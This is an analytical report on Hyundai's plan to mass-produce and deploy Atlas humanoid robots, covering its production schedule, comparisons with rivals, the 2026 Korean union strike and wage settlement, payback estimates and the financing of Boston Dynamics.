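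Reports differ on when the 25,000 robots will arrive. A subheading in *[정의선 취임 6년] ②공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI* (설, 2026) gives 2028 as the date for having 25,000 robots on production lines, but in the article itself 2028 is the date for the production system, and the robots follow in sequence. Lee wrote that the group would use them "over the next few years", and The Investor reported that the group had given no detailed timeline. A date after 2028 is much more believable, because having 25,000 in place by the end of that year would take ten months of full production in the year the factory is due to open.

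The plant schedule also points to a slow start. After the Metaplant in 2028, Atlas is to go to Hyundai's plant in Alabama and then, in 2029, to Kia's in Georgia, according to 최's August report. Alabama has no separate date, and Asia Business Daily and The Investor didn't include that plant when they reported on the plan in May. Even if all three plants start on time, most of the 25,000 robots will probably go to work after 2029.

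### What other makers have managed

No company came close to making 30,000 humanoids in 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide that year, including about 5,200 from AgiBot, the largest Chinese maker, and about 4,200 from its rival Unitree. An unsigned article, Live in the Future's *Boston Dynamics Makes 4 Robots a Month. Hyundai Wants 30,000 a Year*, gives 18,000 for Chinese makers alone, perhaps because it uses a broader count. Either way, Hyundai is planning a single factory that could make more humanoids in a year than the whole industry shipped in 2025. Many of the Chinese robots are smaller and cheaper than Atlas, and their makers don't have to show that each one can work full shifts in a car plant.

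Tesla is the closest comparison because it also makes cars and plans to use its own humanoid in its factories. In March 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. In October he told investors that production would begin by the end of 2026, according to Axios. In January 2026 he said that Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't doing significant work in Tesla's plants. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group and Tesla Face Off Again* reported that Tesla nevertheless decided to stop making its Model S and Model X cars and produce Optimus instead. Tesla missed its first target by a wide margin despite its money and experience with mass production, and Hyundai may miss its target too.

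According to Live in the Future, Figure went from making one robot a day to one an hour in 120 days and has shipped more than 350. The article's claim of a 24-fold increase is right only if the line runs day and night. On a single eight-hour shift, the increase would be eightfold and output would be about 2,000 robots a year. That is still far more than Boston Dynamics is known to make, and it suggests that output can rise quickly once a company has settled the design and lined up its suppliers.

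Live in the Future also calculates that Hyundai needs a 625-fold increase, from 48 robots a year to 30,000, and argues that no maker of complex machines has managed this in two years. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is unfair. Companies build prototypes by hand and in small numbers, so any new product that later sells well will show an enormous increase over its first year. Hyundai plans to open a new factory, and its Metaplant went from no cars to mass production. Boston Dynamics's monthly output in 2027 will be a better early test. A rise from four robots a month to a hundred would still be far below the 2,500 Hyundai wants, but it would show that the production version is ready for a larger factory.

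## Workers, investors and the business case

Hyundai's Korean workers struck for 60 hours in the summer of 2026 in a dispute partly about robots. The settlement gives their union information and talks but no veto, and it doesn't cover the Georgia plant where Atlas is due to start. Cost may be the harder problem, because at the price analysts now quote, Atlas will pay for itself within two years only if each robot does the work of more than one person.

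### What the unions asked for

Kia's union raised the matter first. In September 2025, four months before CES, it asked management to set up an "AI Committee" to protect jobs and labor rights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Calls for "AI Committee"*. Hyundai Motor Group was then preparing to test Atlas in Georgia that October. Kia's managers answered that the company's Employment Stability Committee could deal with AI, since it already discusses production changes at each plant and line.

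On 22 January 2026, the Hyundai union responded to the CES announcement with a letter telling members that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without an agreement between labor and management, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan, sees threat to jobs* (2026). The union wanted to settle guarantees on jobs, pay and transfers before any robots arrived, according to Huxiu's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), a smaller demand than a permanent ban.

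The union also accused Hyundai of moving Korean production to its Metaplant in Georgia. The union put the plant's annual capacity at less than 100,000 vehicles and objected to the plan to raise it above 500,000, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). The union's lower figure was almost certainly output, because the plant's initial capacity was 300,000. The complaint still makes sense, since a plant with that much room to grow could take work from Korea. The plant also uses fewer people. Huxiu counts about 750 robots and 1,450 employees there when production began, roughly one robot for every two workers, compared with one for every seven at a traditional plant.

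At CES, Jang Jaehoon, vice chairman of the Hyundai group, said robots would do dangerous and repetitive work that people avoid. He added that the group would "probably need more jobs", including people to "guide, supervise and maintain" the robots (George, 2026, *Hyundai's Robot Bet Raises A Big Question*). Some of these jobs already exist, such as the trainers' jobs at RMAC. But a robot that creates as much work in a plant as it removes saves no labor. For total employment to rise, the new jobs would have to come from making robots or building more cars, and many of them could be in the United States.

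### The summer strike

Hyundai's annual wage talks opened on 6 May. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the union asked for guaranteed employment and working conditions in connection with AI, and for a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit, or more than 3 trillion won in total. It also wanted the retirement age raised from 60 to 65 and a fixed monthly salary for some workers. The salary demand was most closely tied to automation, because production workers' pay depends on their hours, and a robot that cuts overtime would cut their income even if nobody lost a job.

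On 24 June, union members voted to strike. Support was 92 percent of votes cast, according to Stan's *Hyundai robot strike* (2026), and more than 86 percent of all members, according to Lee. The union then stopped work 15 times between 13 July and 21 August, ending with its first full-day strike since 2016. Industry sources put the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai itself estimated the losses at more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

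Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, overstates the role of robots in the July stoppage by presenting it as a strike against Atlas. 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, lists the main points of dispute as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and does not include robots. The union had also struck for 16 hours in 2025, before Hyundai set a date for Atlas.

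The course of the talks also suggests that the strike ended mostly because Hyundai offered more money, although robots gave the union a new grievance and attracted foreign reporters. In July, Hyundai was offering a monthly raise of 89,000 won, a bonus of 350 percent of monthly pay, 10 million won in cash and 15 shares. The deal of 25 August increased the raise to 100,000 won, the bonus to 400 percent and the cash to 12.7 million won, and kept the 15 shares. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) valued the package at 40.84 million won per member.

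The union got much less than it had asked for on robots, and the reported terms include neither a veto nor the fixed salary. The two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Hyundai also promised to share information about new projects, and the union accepted that robotics and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) were essential to the company's future.

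Hyundai agreed to hire 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the deal as a trade between the speed of automation and job security. The security is modest, since the 500 hires equal only 1.3 percent of the union's 39,638 members. Members approved the deal with 61.55 percent of the votes cast, equal to slightly under half of all members.

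Kia's union had asked for even more. Its demands in May included guaranteed total employment whenever the company introduced new technology, and a requirement that the union agree to board decisions on investment at home and abroad, according to Kim (2026), in *Kia Union Demands Job Guarantees Amid AI, Robotics Push*. It reached a tentative deal without a strike, on the same day as Hyundai's union. A separate agreement on job security fell well short of the guarantee the union had sought. In it, Kia and the union promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry and to try to turn greater competitiveness into stable jobs, as 홍 (2026) reported in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*.

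### What the dispute means for Georgia

None of this is likely to delay the start in 2028. The Metaplant opened without a union, as did the group's plants in Alabama and West Point, Georgia, which are due to get Atlas next. The Korean agreements cover the companies' workers in Korea. The Kia union's demand for a say over foreign investment could have reached the American plants, but the reported settlement doesn't include it. A union could still organize the Metaplant before 2028, but it would have to negotiate a first contract before it could restrict robots there.

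The Korean unions could apply pressure indirectly by striking at home over what the group does in America. Their next chance comes in 2027, when Hyundai and its union will return to a bonus demand they put off this year. The 2026 strike showed that stoppages are expensive and that the union would settle without winning control over robots.

Korean consent matters more for the 25,000 robots that Hyundai and Kia plan to use, because the group will need factories beyond its three American plants, probably including its Korean ones. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* suggests that as many as 25,000 could go to plants in the United States. That is hard to believe, since it would mean more than 8,000 robots per plant, over five times the Metaplant's workforce when production began. The group has set no date for using Atlas in its Korean factories.

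### How many workers a robot must replace

The union argued in January that three workers earning 100 million won each cost 300 million won a year, whereas a robot costs only its upkeep after the initial purchase. The Asia Business Daily (2026), which reported the argument, added a financial-sector estimate that an Atlas would cost about $130,000, or roughly 200 million won. The Korea Times put upkeep at up to 14 million won a year but did not say who made the estimate.

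Each year, a robot would save the pay of the workers it replaces, minus 14 million won for upkeep. Dividing its price of 200 million won by that saving gives the number of years it would take to pay for itself.

| Work taken over by one robot | Pay saved per year | Saving after upkeep | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a worker's | 50 million won | 36 million won | 5.6 years |
| One worker's | 100 million won | 86 million won | 2.3 years |
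| Two workers' | 200 million won | 186 million won | 1.1 years |
| Three workers' | 300 million won | 286 million won | 8 months |

Hyundai believes an Atlas can earn back its price within two years, according to Carscoops. On these figures, each robot would have to save 114 million won in pay a year, slightly more than one worker is paid. The payback time depends mainly on how much human work a robot replaces, which depends on its speed, its hours and how often someone has to help it.

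The union's figure of three workers is probably based on a robot working around the clock. Hyundai's Korean plants run two shifts, so a robot as fast as a person could replace at most two workers at one station. If a robot worked at 70 percent of human speed for both shifts, and one technician per shift looked after ten robots, it would do the work of 1.4 people but need 0.2 of a person's time, for a net saving of 1.2 workers. It would pay for itself in 1.9 years, close to Hyundai's estimate. At 40 percent of human speed, it would take 4.3 years.

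Hyundai's two-year payback estimate is plausible but unproven, because no working speed for Atlas has been published. These estimates also don't account for how long the robot lasts. If it wore out after five years, a robot that replaced half a worker would lose money, while one that replaced two workers would have paid for itself several times over.

The price of Atlas affects the payback period less than the amount of work it does. Each robot would reportedly cost $140,000 to make in the first phase of mass production, $10,000 more than the estimated price. If a robot replaces one worker, using the higher figure lengthens the payback period only from 2.3 years to 2.5. But if Boston Dynamics sells to Hyundai below cost, the group still bears the loss. The payback period also depends on the wage. The union's figure of 100 million won a year is for a Korean worker, but Atlas will start in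 Georgia. If a worker there costs 80 million won a year, the robot would take three years to pay for itself.

Even if the robots paid for themselves quickly, they would do little to lower the price of a car. Jung Juncheul, Hyundai's head of manufacturing, told reporters at CES that labor makes up 5 to 10 percent of the cost of manufacturing a vehicle, according to George. Replacing a fifth of that labor with robots would save 1 to 2 percent of the manufacturing cost, before subtracting the cost of the robots. At $130,000 each, 25,000 robots would cost $3.25 billion.

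### Who pays for Boston Dynamics

On 16 July, the day after the first three days of partial strikes ended, Hyundai Motor Group said it would buy SoftBank's remaining stake of roughly 10 percent in Boston Dynamics. The South Korean newspaper Maeil Business put the price at about $325 million, according to WardsAuto. At that price, the whole company is worth about $3.25 billion, three times its value in the 2021 deal. The purchase had probably closed by late August, when WardsAuto described Boston Dynamics as wholly owned, though it gave no closing date.

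Hyundai is paying for growth that has yet to happen. In January, Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said the company aimed for about $100 million in revenue in 2026, so the July price valued it at more than 30 times that target. The company would need to sell only about 770 Atlas robots at $130,000 each to bring in another $100 million. But it had a net loss of about 440 billion won in 2024.

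The car business has to cover such losses. José Muñoz, Hyundai's chief executive, told investors in August that car sales would help fund the group's move into robots and self-driving vehicles, WardsAuto reported. Cars bring in nearly 80 percent of Hyundai's revenue, but they were earning less. In the first quarter of 2026, American tariffs helped push operating profit down by 30.8 percent even though sales rose, according to Lee. Hyundai can afford Boston Dynamics, but it made the wider use of Atlas conditional on "business requirements", and more bad quarters would give it a reason to invoke that condition.

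Boston Dynamics has also lost senior managers. Playter stepped down as chief executive in February 2026, a month after presenting Atlas at CES, and by May Semafor was reporting an exodus from the company's top ranks. New leaders now have to increase production and bring in customers on a schedule their predecessors announced.

Listing Boston Dynamics on the stock market could bring in outside money. According to Carscoops, Hyundai said full ownership gave it more freedom over a possible initial public offering. Hyundai has not set a date. A listing would also require Boston Dynamics to publish audited accounts and explain its risks, so outsiders would learn far more about Atlas's costs and orders than the companies have disclosed so far.

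### The August investor day

Investors bid Hyundai's shares up to record highs in January on hopes for its robots. Many expected more detail at the investor day on 26 August, but the Korean brokerage NH Investment and Securities was disappointed. The next day, its analyst Ha Neul cut his target for Hyundai's share price from 760,000 won to 620,000 (고, 2026, *현대차 로보틱스 신사업 구체화 부재에 목표주가 하향, NH투자증권 “기대감 점점 낮아진다”*). Ha thought the robotics business was on schedule but expected enthusiasm for it to fade because Hyundai had announced no new robotics plans.

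Even the lower target was 52 percent above Hyundai's share price, which had closed at 408,000 won on the day of the event. Ha also expected hybrids, which earn Hyundai more than its electric or petrol cars, to lift profit margins by 2030.

The optimistic case for Atlas depends on building many robots. In early September, LS Securities estimated that 30,000 robots would bring Hyundai Mobis 1.4 trillion won in business. The group could earn that even if outside customers were slow to buy, but it would have to make 30,000 Atlas robots, far more than Mobis's planned actuator plant could supply in a year.
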